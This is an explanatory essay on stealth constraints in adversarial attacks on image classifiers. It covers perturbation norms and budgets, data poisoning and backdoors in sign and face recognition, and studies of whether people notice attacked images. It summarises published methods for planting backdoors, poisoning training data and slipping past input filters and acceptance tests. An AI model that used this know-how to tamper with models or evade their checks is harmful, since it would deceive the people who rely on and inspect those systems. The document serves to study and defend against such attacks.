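# Stealth constraints in attacks on deep networks: limits on input perturbation and on changes in a model's behaviour

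## Two ways to attack a network, and who might notice

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. An attacker usually wants a neural network to give wrong answers on chosen inputs without anyone noticing. Researchers express the need to go unnoticed as a stealth constraint, a condition that an attack must satisfy, besides succeeding, in order to stay hidden. Two such constraints are common. One limits how much the attacker may change an input, and the other limits how much a tampered network's answers may change on inputs the attacker isn't targeting. How well either constraint hides an attack depends on who is checking and what they examine.

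A network that reads traffic signs from a car's camera is a classifier, a function that maps an input, here the pixel values of an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes one built from 8,612 images of US signs, with three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes on the results, called its activations. The last layer produces a probability for each class, say 0.96 for "stop", and the network returns the class with the highest probability.

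A training program sets a network's weights by adjusting them over many passes through labelled images to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's probabilities are from the correct labels. A confident wrong answer adds a lot to the loss, while a confident right one adds almost nothing. Once training stops, the network's answer depends on the image and the weights, so an attacker has two things to change. In *A Tale of Evil Twins*, Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019) treat changing the image and changing the weights as two ways to produce the same wrong answer.

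### Altering the input, altering the model, or both

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a model give a wrong answer. The attacker leaves the model itself unchanged. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The target classifier gave the wrong answer they had chosen in every lab photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. They had white-box access, meaning a full description of the network including its weights, and used it to compute the stickers' design. An attacker with black-box access sees only the network's inputs and outputs.

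The other way to attack a network is to poison the model instead of altering the input. The attacker tampers with the model's training data or weights so that it misbehaves on chosen inputs. A poisoned sign reader might read every stop sign correctly except the one at a particular crossing, even with no sticker on it. This suits attackers who cannot alter the input when the model is used. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer cannot edit those emails, but can send messages that end up in the filter's training data.

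"Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks" describes an attack on a network that tells dogs from fish. The researchers picked one test photograph as the target, added a single doctored image to 1,800 ordinary training images, and retrained the network's last layer. They repeated this for 1,099 different targets, and the network misclassified every one. Accuracy on the test images fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The attack is called clean-label poisoning because the doctored image carried a label that a human reviewer would accept.

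The perfect score somewhat overstates the method's effectiveness. Shafahi and colleagues point out that the last layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 examples, so it could memorise almost anything. When they retrained all the layers of another network, they used 50 doctored images per target and succeeded at most 60% of the time. *MetaPoison* (2020) later demonstrated clean-label poisoning in the still harder case where the victim trains the network from scratch.

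A backdoor uses both routes. It is hidden behaviour in a poisoned model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Gu and colleagues added falsely labelled images of signs with a small yellow square to the training data, and the network learned to connect the square with the wrong answer. In one version of the attack, where the square was meant to cause any wrong answer, the square and the poisoning each had little effect alone. A clean network scored 90.0% on ordinary signs and 82.0% on signs with the square. The poisoned network scored 86.4% on ordinary signs and 1.3% on signs with the square.

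The team also put a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. A poisoned network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. In the taxonomy of attacks published by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, backdoors are the only attacks that require control over both training data and test data. In return, the attacker can choose an unremarkable pattern and train the network to react to it, whereas Eykholt and colleagues had to use whatever stickers would fool an existing network.

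None of this measures the danger on actual roads. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial vehicle models, and 28 of the 30 combinations they tested had no effect. They suspect one major cause is that these cars remember a detected sign until they have passed it. An attack that hides a sign must then succeed at every moment when the car might detect the sign, while an attack that fakes one has to succeed only once. Consistent with this, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports 97% success at making production cars display a false sign.

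### What the attacker wants besides success

Pang and colleagues describe three goals for an attacker. The attack should work (efficacy), the altered input should still look like the original (fidelity), and the model should behave as before on all other inputs (specificity). No attack fully achieves all three, because changing the model's answer requires changing the input, the model or both. An adversarial example against an unmodified model loses some fidelity but no specificity. Poisoning that leaves the target input untouched loses some specificity but no fidelity, and a backdoor loses a little of each.

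The attack success rate measures efficacy as the share of attacked inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer. The stealth constraints apply to the other two aims, fidelity and specificity. For fidelity, researchers set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest allowed change to an input. For specificity, Pang and colleagues set a behavioural bound, δ, which is the largest allowed average change in the model's outputs over a reference set of non-target inputs.

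An attacker can check both numbers alone, but they may not correspond to anything an inspector would notice. "Inspector" can also mean at least four different things.

### Four inspectors

**A person viewing inputs** could be a driver passing the sign or a reviewer paging through training images. People are poor at spotting tiny changes in pixel values and good at noticing things that look out of place, though they tolerate a lot of what they notice. The stickers on Eykholt's stop sign are in plain view, but the team shaped them to resemble graffiti, reasoning that people expect vandalism and ignore it. The team had little choice about making the stickers visible, because a change too faint for a camera to register cannot fool a network that relies on the camera.

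Whether a person notices an attack also depends on whether they have the original image for comparison. In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge attack images with and without the clean version, collecting more than 1,500 responses. They ran the study because attack papers regularly claimed that people would not notice the changes but rarely tested this. Even a careful viewer cannot tell from the images how the model behaves on other inputs.

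**An automatic input filter** checks each input before the system acts on it. It works with exact numbers, so it can detect a footprint (a measurable difference between clean and attacked data) that no person would see. But it detects only differences in what it measures, and a smaller change is not always safer for the attacker. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes a filter for a robot's vision system that rejected any image whose internal features lay far from those of all known training images. It worked only against small perturbations. Larger ones made the attack image's features indistinguishable from those of the attacker's target class, although the image still looked nothing like that class to a person. Such filters have a bad record against attackers who know about them. NIST cites work by Carlini and Wagner that got past ten detection methods.

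**An acceptance test.** Here somebody runs the finished model on held-out data and looks at the score. In the scenario that Gu and colleagues study, a customer pays an outside firm to train a network and accepts the result if its clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on ordinary untampered images, reaches an agreed level. This catches crude sabotage. It cannot catch a backdoor directly, because the held-out images do not contain the trigger. Gu and colleagues built three networks that read stop signs as speed limits, each with its own trigger:

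| Network | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Stop signs with trigger read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues call the overall accuracy comparable to the honest network's and conclude that the poisoned networks would pass an acceptance test. The first column supports this, at least for the square and the flower. In the second column, however, all three poisoned networks did worse than the honest one on ordinary speed-limit signs, the bomb version by 12 points. A customer who checked accuracy class by class, and had an honest network to compare with, would have had reason to be suspicious. How much an acceptance test reveals therefore depends on how finely the tester breaks down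 the score.

**Examining activations and weights** requires the model's internals, which rules out anyone who only rents access to the model. In their sign reader, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in a late layer that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. They found these neurons by comparing average activations on images with and without the trigger, which an inspector who does not know the trigger cannot do. NIST lists methods that do not require knowing the trigger. Activation clustering, which requires the training data, groups training examples by the activations they produce, in the hope that the poisoned ones end up together. Trigger reconstruction searches for a pattern that reliably changes the model's answers, and assumes that the trigger sits in a fixed place.

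A perturbation budget is meant to get an attack past the first of these inspectors, and a behavioural bound past the third. Neither restricts what a filter may measure or what somebody may find in the weights.

### From spam filters to backdoors

People were deliberately fooling classifiers well before deep learning. Biggio and Roli date the first adversarial examples to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get an email past a linear spam filter. These changes also had to keep the message readable because spammers want people to read it, so this limit had little to do with hiding the attack from people.

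*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), work that dates from 2013, applied the same idea to malicious PDF files. The attacker had to stay within a maximum distance of the original file, and the distance was meant to reflect the effort of making the changes.

Also in 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues arrived at nearly the same technique in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, but with a different aim. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group was trying to understand what deep networks learn, so they searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's answer. They expected visible changes to the object or its background, but the changes they found were almost imperceptible.

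Szegedy and colleagues named these images "adversarial examples" and compared them with images distorted by random noise. A network still labelled 51% of handwritten digits correctly under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them. It labelled none of the adversarial versions correctly, though they had only about a sixteenth of the distortion. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that linear classifiers have the same problem, so depth was not the cause.

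The small size of the perturbations was first a finding about networks, and a good deal of later work turned it into a rule for attackers. Biggio and Roli call this the main misconception in the area. They argue that a real attacker who can change an input up to a given limit would use that freedom to make the wrong answer as confident as possible, and has no reason to look for the smallest change that works.

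*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) presented a single faint pattern that causes errors on most natural images. The pattern works rather like a trigger, though nobody planted it in the model. Gu and colleagues planted triggers in 2017. Chen, Liu and colleagues then did the same to face recognition systems in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017). With about 50 poisoned images in a training set of around 600,000, they reached an attack success rate above 90%. In one demonstration, the trigger was a pair of reading glasses. For stealth, they wanted the trigger to be hard to notice even for people who examine the poisoned images, and the model to perform normally on everything else.

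The wording of the older constraint has barely changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that results from a small, well-crafted perturbation, where "small" means small in a certain norm, a measure of distance.

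## Limiting the size of an input change

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. Subtract the original list from the attacked one and the result is a third list, the perturbation. A norm boils the perturbation down to a single number for its size, and the budget ε caps that number. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula for a list v with n entries:

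‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Four versions turn up in the literature:

- L1, with p = 1, adds up the sizes of all the changes.
- L2, with p = 2, is ordinary straight-line distance: square the changes, add them, take the square root.
- L∞ is what the formula approaches as p grows without limit. It equals the largest single change and ignores all the others.
- L0 counts the entries that changed, by however much. The formula breaks down at p = 0, so L0 is a norm in name only.

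For an original image x, the chosen norm and budget ε permit every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε. This set is called the norm ball around x. Only the L2 ball is round. The L∞ ball, for example, is a box, because each value may change by up to ε independently of the others. A permitted image must also be a valid image, so every value must lie between the darkest and brightest levels, and an ordinary file stores only whole levels from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner let their attacks compute with fractions and round at the end. Most earlier work had ignored the rounding, which rarely matters when every value changes by 10% but can make an attack with much smaller changes fail.

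Papers measure perturbations in different units, which can make their limits hard to compare. Some scale pixel values from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255, so "8/255" and "8" may be the same budget. L0 sometimes counts pixels and sometimes counts each pixel's red, green and blue values separately, which can triple the figure. Carlini and Wagner count pixels because they think it makes little sense for an attacker to be able to change one colour of a pixel but not another.

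### One image, two changes

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, three per pixel, here scaled from 0 to 1. One attacker might shift every value by 8/255, about 0.031, which adds a faint speckle to the whole image. Another might turn a black patch of 4 by 4 pixels white, which changes only 48 values, each by the full range.

The speckle has an L2 size of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. The patch comes to √48, or about 6.93.

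| Norm | Speckle, 8/255 everywhere | 4 by 4 patch, black to white | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (colour values) | 3,072 | 48 | Patch |
| L1 | 96.4 | 48 | Patch |
| L2 | 1.74 | 6.93 | Speckle |
| L∞ | 0.031 | 1 | Speckle |

Which attack is smaller depends on the norm, so calling a perturbation "small" without naming the norm tells the reader very little. An L∞ budget of 8/255 rules out the patch, and an L0 budget of 48 rules out the speckle. The patch figures are maxima. On mid-grey pixels, no value can move by more than about half the range, which halves the last three patch figures.

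Budgets in different norms don't convert into each other either. An L2 budget of 0.5, a common choice for images of this size, lets an attacker shift every value by about 2.3 brightness levels, well inside an L∞ limit of 8 levels. If the attacker changes only one value, the same budget allows a shift of 127 levels, which is far outside that limit.

The speckle also shows why L∞ became popular with people who study how networks fail. Suppose a linear classifier computes a score by multiplying each input value by a weight and adding up the results. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* points out that an attacker can raise the score by increasing every value that has a positive weight and decreasing every value that has a negative one. If each value changes by ε, the score rises by ε × n × m, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. The possible effect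 of a fixed L∞ budget therefore grows with the resolution. A budget of 8/255 moves no value by more than about 3%, but it can raise the score by about 96 times m for the 32 by 32 image and about 8,400 times m for Carlini and Wagner's 299 by 299 ImageNet images.

### A hard limit or a penalty

An attacker can respect a budget in two ways. With a hard limit, the search for a wrong answer stays inside the norm ball, and any step that leaves the ball gets pulled back to it. With a penalty, nothing is strictly off limits, but size counts against a candidate image. Carlini and Wagner minimise a sum of this kind:

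distance(x, x′) + c × f(x′)

Here f measures how far the network is from giving the attacker's answer, and the weight c sets how much f counts relative to distance. On handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded but changed the images more than necessary.

Pang and colleagues note that setting a hard limit is, in theory, equivalent to setting a weight on the corresponding penalty, and they switch to the penalty form because it is easier to optimise. But this equivalence holds for one image at a time, so using the same weight for many images will generally produce changes of different sizes.

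*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists two common measures of robustness, the worst loss an attacker can cause within a fixed perturbation budget and the average or median distance to the nearest successful attack. The fixed budget is more useful for judging a claim of stealth because it limits the change to every image in the test, whereas a low average distance can include a few badly disfigured images.

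### Where the customary budgets came from

The oldest argument for a particular budget is based on the precision of image files. Digital images often use 8 bits per value, so they discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that a classifier should not react to differences smaller than the precision of its inputs, and proposes an ε small enough that the camera or the file would discard the change. Its demonstration on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, used ε = 0.007, the size of the smallest bit after the network converted the pixel values. Carlini and Wagner later also fooled an ImageNet classifier by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel.

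This argument supports only changes of about one level or less, but the same paper used much larger ones. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, it used ε = 0.25, or about 64 levels. The justification was that each pixel is roughly either "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should cope with large changes, and that people can still read the digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour images in ten classes, it used 0.1 on rescaled data without giving a reason. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites other early experiments on ImageNet with L∞ budgets from 2 to 32, all of which produced error rates of around 63% to 69%.

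L∞ budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8 levels out of 255 for CIFAR-10 became standard after *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). The paper used these budgets in training networks on adversarial examples to make the networks resistant, but gives no derivation for either. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues released their code and invited others to attack their networks, and testing new attacks on those networks became common practice.

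By this time many budgets no longer kept changes invisible. A budget of 0.3 lets each pixel change by up to 76 levels. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that retraining the MNIST network with budgets from 0.1 to 1.0 failed above 0.3, and describes this as understandable because distortion that large is easy to see. In a footnote to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues remark that perturbations in recent work are usually large enough to perceive, and cite Mądry's paper among the examples.

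Benchmarks then standardised the budgets. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard of networks that resist attack, with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. It took its budgets from the existing literature, using 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet.

| L∞ budget | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
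|---|---|---|---|
| *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* | 0.25 | 0.1 (rescaled data) | 0.007 (network's own scale) |
| Mądry and colleagues | 0.3 | 8/255 | – |
| Croce and colleagues | – | 8/255 | 4/255 |

Some evaluations look for the smallest change that works instead of choosing a budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) does this under all four norms on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A different entry comes first under each norm in its CIFAR-10 rankings, much as the worked example suggests.

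### The same limit on training images

Clean-label poisoning attacks apply the same kind of budget to the altered training images. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, show both ways of setting the limit. They describe the attack by Shafahi and colleagues as penalising an altered image's distance from an ordinary image of the labelled class, while matching the target image in the network's internal features. Their own attack instead sets a hard L∞ limit, ε, which they define as the largest change that isn't immediately perceptible.

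Zhu and colleagues also found that limiting the size of a change doesn't always hide it. When they extended the older attack to several networks at once, it had to match hundreds or thousands of feature values in each, and it often did so by adding visible parts of the target to the image. One altered photograph of a hook contained a fish's tail, and another contained nearly a whole fish. They expect that human workers would notice. Their alternative only requires the target's features to lie among those of several poisoned images, and it left almost no trace of the fish.

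Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, planted a backdoor by changing each pixel value in selected training images by at most 16/255, twice the usual CIFAR-10 limit for test images. On a 32 by 32 image, this permits an L2 change of up to about 3.48. None of the altered images contained the trigger, and all kept their correct labels. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images altered, the attack success rate was 85.3% on one common type of network and 72.9% and 75.2% on two others. Clean accuracy on the first network fell from 92.3% to 92.2%.

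A training-set attack has a second quantity to keep small, the number of altered images. With the limit held at 16/255, Souri and colleagues got these results on the first network:

| Altered training images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 24.7% |
| 100 | 49.8% |
| 250 | 72.5% |
| 500 | 85.3% |

So "16/255" alone doesn't measure how much tampering took place. The L∞ limit also doesn't apply to the trigger that the attacker adds once the network is in use, which is a small, colourful patch in plain view. Souri and colleagues rightly limit their claim that the attack is hidden to the training stage.

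### What the budget is for

The budget is meant partly to keep an image's true label unchanged. If an attacker may turn a cat into a dog, a network that answers "dog" hasn't made a mistake. Croce and colleagues rely on the established budgets because, within them, the correct answer should stay the same for every image. Mądry and colleagues point out that this must fail under L∞ when an attacker may change every value by more than 0.5, which is enough to turn any picture into uniform grey. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, but no classifier can recognise grey squares, so the test must have used a weak attack.

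Limiting the size of a change does not guarantee that it is hidden. Pang and colleagues introduce the norm ball as a way to make the attack evasive, and Mądry and colleagues say they chose their set of permitted images to capture perceptual similarity. Neither group tested this with viewers, and Carlini and Wagner warn that no norm matches human judgement perfectly. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple automatic detectors catch AutoAttack's images almost perfectly when changes are limited to 8/255.

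The budget also turns robustness into something researchers can define and, with effort, prove. Mądry and colleagues write the defender's problem as

minimise over θ the average of [ max over permitted x′ of L(θ, x′, y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label and L for the loss. The inner part is the attacker, who looks for the worst permitted image. The outer part is the defender, who adjusts the weights to make that worst case as harmless as possible. If the loss is small for every image in the ball, no permitted attack works, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Without a stated set of permitted images, such a guarantee would have no content.

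Checking the guarantee means measuring robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still gets right whatever an attacker does within the budget. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly for norm balls is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no known method stays practical as the problem grows. Researchers therefore estimate upper and lower bounds instead. An attack gives an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed on more images. A certificate, a proof that no permitted change can alter the network's answer, gives a lower bound, which is often far too low.

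A network's accuracy against a particular attack is an upper bound on its robust accuracy, and a stronger attack can lower that bound. Mądry's MNIST network scored 93.2% against one run of a 40-step attack, but 89.3% against 100 steps and 20 random starting points with the same limit on perturbation size.

The appropriate limit depends on its purpose. Handwritten digits can stay legible under very large changes, but a change to a photograph may have to stay within one or two intensity levels per pixel to be invisible. A certificate can be stated for any limit. An attack within 8/255 on CIFAR-10 meets the field's usual standard for keeping the label, but determining whether anyone would notice the change requires separate evidence.

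### Do attackers need small changes?

Gilmer and colleagues argue that real attackers hardly ever face the rules that this research sets for them. They counted well over fifty papers in which the attacker receives a random image and may alter it only within a norm ball. They then asked what actual attackers must preserve:

| What the attacker must preserve | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|
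| Everything visible: nobody can tell the result from the original | None found |
| The content of a given original | A pirated boxing broadcast, cropped or refilmed to defeat copyright matching |
| An unsuspicious appearance | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Some payload, in any form | Spam, or malware that still runs |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

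The empty first row is central to their argument. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker's input would have to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. Viewers of a pirated match don't mind an odd crop, and a spammer can compose an image from scratch, so it doesn't have to stay close to any original.

Gilmer and colleagues are especially critical of the stop sign example, a favourite in the field. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, since the wind also blows them over. Gilmer and colleagues concede that subtlety can help an attacker by providing deniability and more time before anyone reacts, but an attacker who can't make a subtle change will make an obvious one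 instead.

Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, adds that many systems run without anyone watching. For example, a service that verifies millions of faces is built so that people don't have to look at them. An attacker can also always wait until no one is looking.

Evidence about real attackers supports the same conclusion, though it is incomplete. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers get by with simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore not given these defences priority. (Gradients show how the loss responds to each input value, and most of the attacks above depend on them.) They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also obtained about 9,000 web pages for which a commercial phishing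 detector had given uncertain results in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and in a small sample of the rest they found decades-old tricks.

This evidence has a gap because a well-hidden attack might never reach an incident database. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this, saying they can't yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients. Their claim is also more about effort than visibility. A phishing page has to look right to its victim, so its author cares about its appearance, but not about its distance from some original.

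*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the same argument to systems that watch network traffic for intruders. Outsiders can't see such a system's gradients and usually can't query it. The features it measures also depend on one another, so an attacker can't set each one independently. The paper concludes that resource-intensive defences against gradient-based attacks have little benefit for these systems.

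Carlini and colleagues accept much of this. They call the norm-ball setting "highly limited" and agree that it doesn't match real threats well. But they defend it as a minimum standard, because a network that fails against small, bounded changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. Ian Goodfellow co-wrote this reply, Gilmer's critique, and the 2014 paper containing the 8-bit argument.

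Carlini and colleagues also have a reason unrelated to attackers for running the test. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, while a deliberate search for the worst case may find it. Gilmer and colleagues explicitly exclude such uses from their criticism.

The reply is convincing for an attacker who can edit pixels directly. That attacker can make any change within the norm ball as well as larger ones, so a network that fails the easier test will also fail the harder one. The reply is less convincing when the attacker must work through a physical object or network traffic. A sticker can change an image far more than any norm bound allows, but nobody can adjust each pixel in a car's camera by three levels. Some bounded attacks are therefore unrealistic in these settings, and a network could fail the test yet be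 hard to attack in practice.

Training a network to resist small perturbations can also reduce its accuracy on ordinary images. Mądry's larger CIFAR-10 network scored 95.2% on ordinary images after normal training, but 87.3% after training to resist attacks. Under the strongest attack tested, the attack-trained version scored 45.8%. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone would want a sign reader that handles tiny perturbations better but ordinary signs worse.

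The objection is weaker when the altered images are training data, because a person may well look at them before they do any harm. Zhu and colleagues have human labellers in mind, and a labeller who sees a fish in a picture of a hook can discard the picture. But the labeller normally has no original to compare it with. The attacker needs an image that looks ordinary under its label, and a limit on its distance from the original is only a rough proxy for this.

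## Does a small change look small to people?

A perturbation budget hides an attack from people only if two premises hold:

1. If a change is small in the chosen norm, the altered image looks like the original.
2. If the altered image looks like the original, it passes a human check.

Attack papers seldom spell these premises out. Researchers who have shown attacked images to viewers have found exceptions to both.

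### Same size, different picture

A norm compares two images one value at a time and ignores how the values are arranged. If an image of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, every black value turns white and every white value turns black. This is the largest change such an image allows under any norm, though a viewer still sees stripes. Photographs are less extreme, but Borji shows with a handwritten digit that a slight rotation or shift that people barely notice can produce a large distance.

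The opposite error, in which a numerically small change is obvious to people, matters more for a claim of stealth. *A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (2018) shows a 6 that becomes a 5 when one pixel changes, a difference of less than 1% in L2. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give an ImageNet example in which an L2 change of 19 is enough to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same L2 size is imperceptible. They expect this in any collection of images with small objects, because covering a small object takes only a small change.

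Tramèr and colleagues also measured how often changes to an image within a set limit can change people's answers. For each of 100 MNIST digits, a program searched for a slightly altered version that people would read as a different digit. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. The researchers counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the labellers chose the same new digit.

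| Limit on the change | Label changed, program | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0, about 26 pixels on average | 55% | – |
| L∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Careless labelling can't explain these figures, since all the labellers gave the same answer for 98 of 100 untouched digits. The 0.3 row matters most because 0.3 is the standard MNIST budget, which is supposed to leave the correct answer unchanged. Yet the program found a permitted change that altered the label for about one digit in five, and a better search might find more.

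Tramèr's co-author Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen had earlier named such images invariance adversarial examples. People change their answer but the network doesn't, so the network is wrong. Training against ordinary adversarial examples makes this worse. Among the images that people relabelled at 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, and a network trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 never did.

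A network can be proven robust to small changes and still disagree with people about the changed images. One network came with a proof that it would keep the correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any change up to 0.4. On the program's 100 altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade ones, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed the original label even when the change had made that label wrong.

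Choosing a better budget doesn't fully solve this. Suppose r is the size of the smallest change that makes people see a different class in a given image. A network trained to ignore every change smaller than r can still fail on larger changes that people consider irrelevant, such as a slight shift. If the training budget exceeds r, the network learns to ignore at least one change that makes people see a different class. Avoiding both problems would require a distance measure under which images of the same class are always closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had the measure could label a new image by finding the nearest labelled image.

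The experiment shows that the budget alone doesn't rule out an obvious change. It doesn't show that ordinary attacks turn threes into fives, because the researchers set out to change people's answers, whereas most attackers want to change only the network's.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies the related case of images that a network still recognises when people no longer can. Its planned test with viewers includes random noise of the same L2 size as a control, to separate the effect of the designed pattern from the effect of degrading the picture. So far it reports only automatic substitutes for the viewers' answers.

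### When a change becomes visible

People notice an alteration long before it changes their label for the image. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, therefore measured how strong a change must be before viewers notice it. They used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels, and applied ten patterns of change to each, two from standard attacks and eight of their own design. Viewers pressed an arrow key to strengthen the pattern step by step and stopped when the image looked just noticeably different. They could also step back to see the original.

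The designed patterns allowed a neat test. If a pattern changes s values by a levels each, its norm is

a × s^(1/p)

Two patterns that change the same number of values should therefore become visible at the same a, whatever p is. If they don't, no norm of this family can describe what people notice. The researchers can draw this conclusion without assuming a particular p or threshold.

The prediction failed. In the cat image, viewers noticed a change to 288 scattered red values when it reached a median of 62 levels, but they noticed a change to 288 red values around the eyes at 37. In the panda image, they noticed a change to 288 scattered red values at 57.5 levels, but at 31 when the 288 changes covered all three colours of 96 pixels.

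In the panda image, viewers noticed a change to a central square of 101 by 101 pixels at a median of 6 levels, but noticed a change to the entire image only at 9.5, even though that change was larger under every norm. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's edges stood out against the black and white animal.

None of the alternatives tested fitted either, including SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, and distances between a network's internal features. The 3-norm came closest, but hardly anyone uses it. The experiment covered only three photographs, and 26 of the 68 participants failed attention checks, leaving 42. Viewers also watched each change grow, which is probably the easiest way to spot one.

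Sen and colleagues looked at why researchers use these norms. Of 32 papers they surveyed, 27 used pixel norms, and each of those 27 had more than 100 citations. About 20% of the 27 assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, half used norms because earlier papers had, and the rest gave no reason.

*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) reports that when people picked the images closest to an original, their choices were consistent across individuals and could differ from those based on a norm. This consistency suggests that another measure could match human judgement better than a norm does.

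Some norms match human judgement better than others, though. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019), 18 people in a controlled viewing room rated 360 attacked images beside their originals, on a scale from "imperceptible" to "very annoying". Among the measures tested, L2 had a rank correlation of 0.958 with the ratings and L∞ only 0.645, where 1 means two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

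Fezza and colleagues conclude that norms are unsuitable for measuring how small a change looks to people, but in their own results L2 ranked the images better than SSIM (0.939) and nearly as well as the best of fifteen specialised measures (0.973). However, the images ranged from untouched-looking to badly damaged, and ranking such a wide range is easier than finding the point where a faint change becomes visible.

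### Twenty attacks and 1,526 responses

Liu and colleagues at the University of Kansas made the broadest comparison, reproducing 20 published attacks in 23 settings on six image collections. Half the attacks alter inputs to an unmodified network and half plant backdoors. When an attack needed a perturbation budget, they usually set it to 8 levels out of 255. They applied 24 measures of image similarity or quality to 1,000 images per attack and collection, then tested the attacks on computer science students at three institutions.

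Each questionnaire showed 20 images or pairs of images. One group saw every image beside its original and judged whether the two were identical. A second group first saw three clean images from the same collection, then judged single images. A third group judged single images with nothing to compare them to. The 1,526 responses contained 30,369 judgements.

| What viewers could compare with | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged | Gap |
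|---|---|---|---|
| The original, side by side | 75.9% | 5.2% | 70.7 points |
| Three clean sample images | 62.2% | 12.5% | 49.7 points |
| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.7% | 44.2 points |

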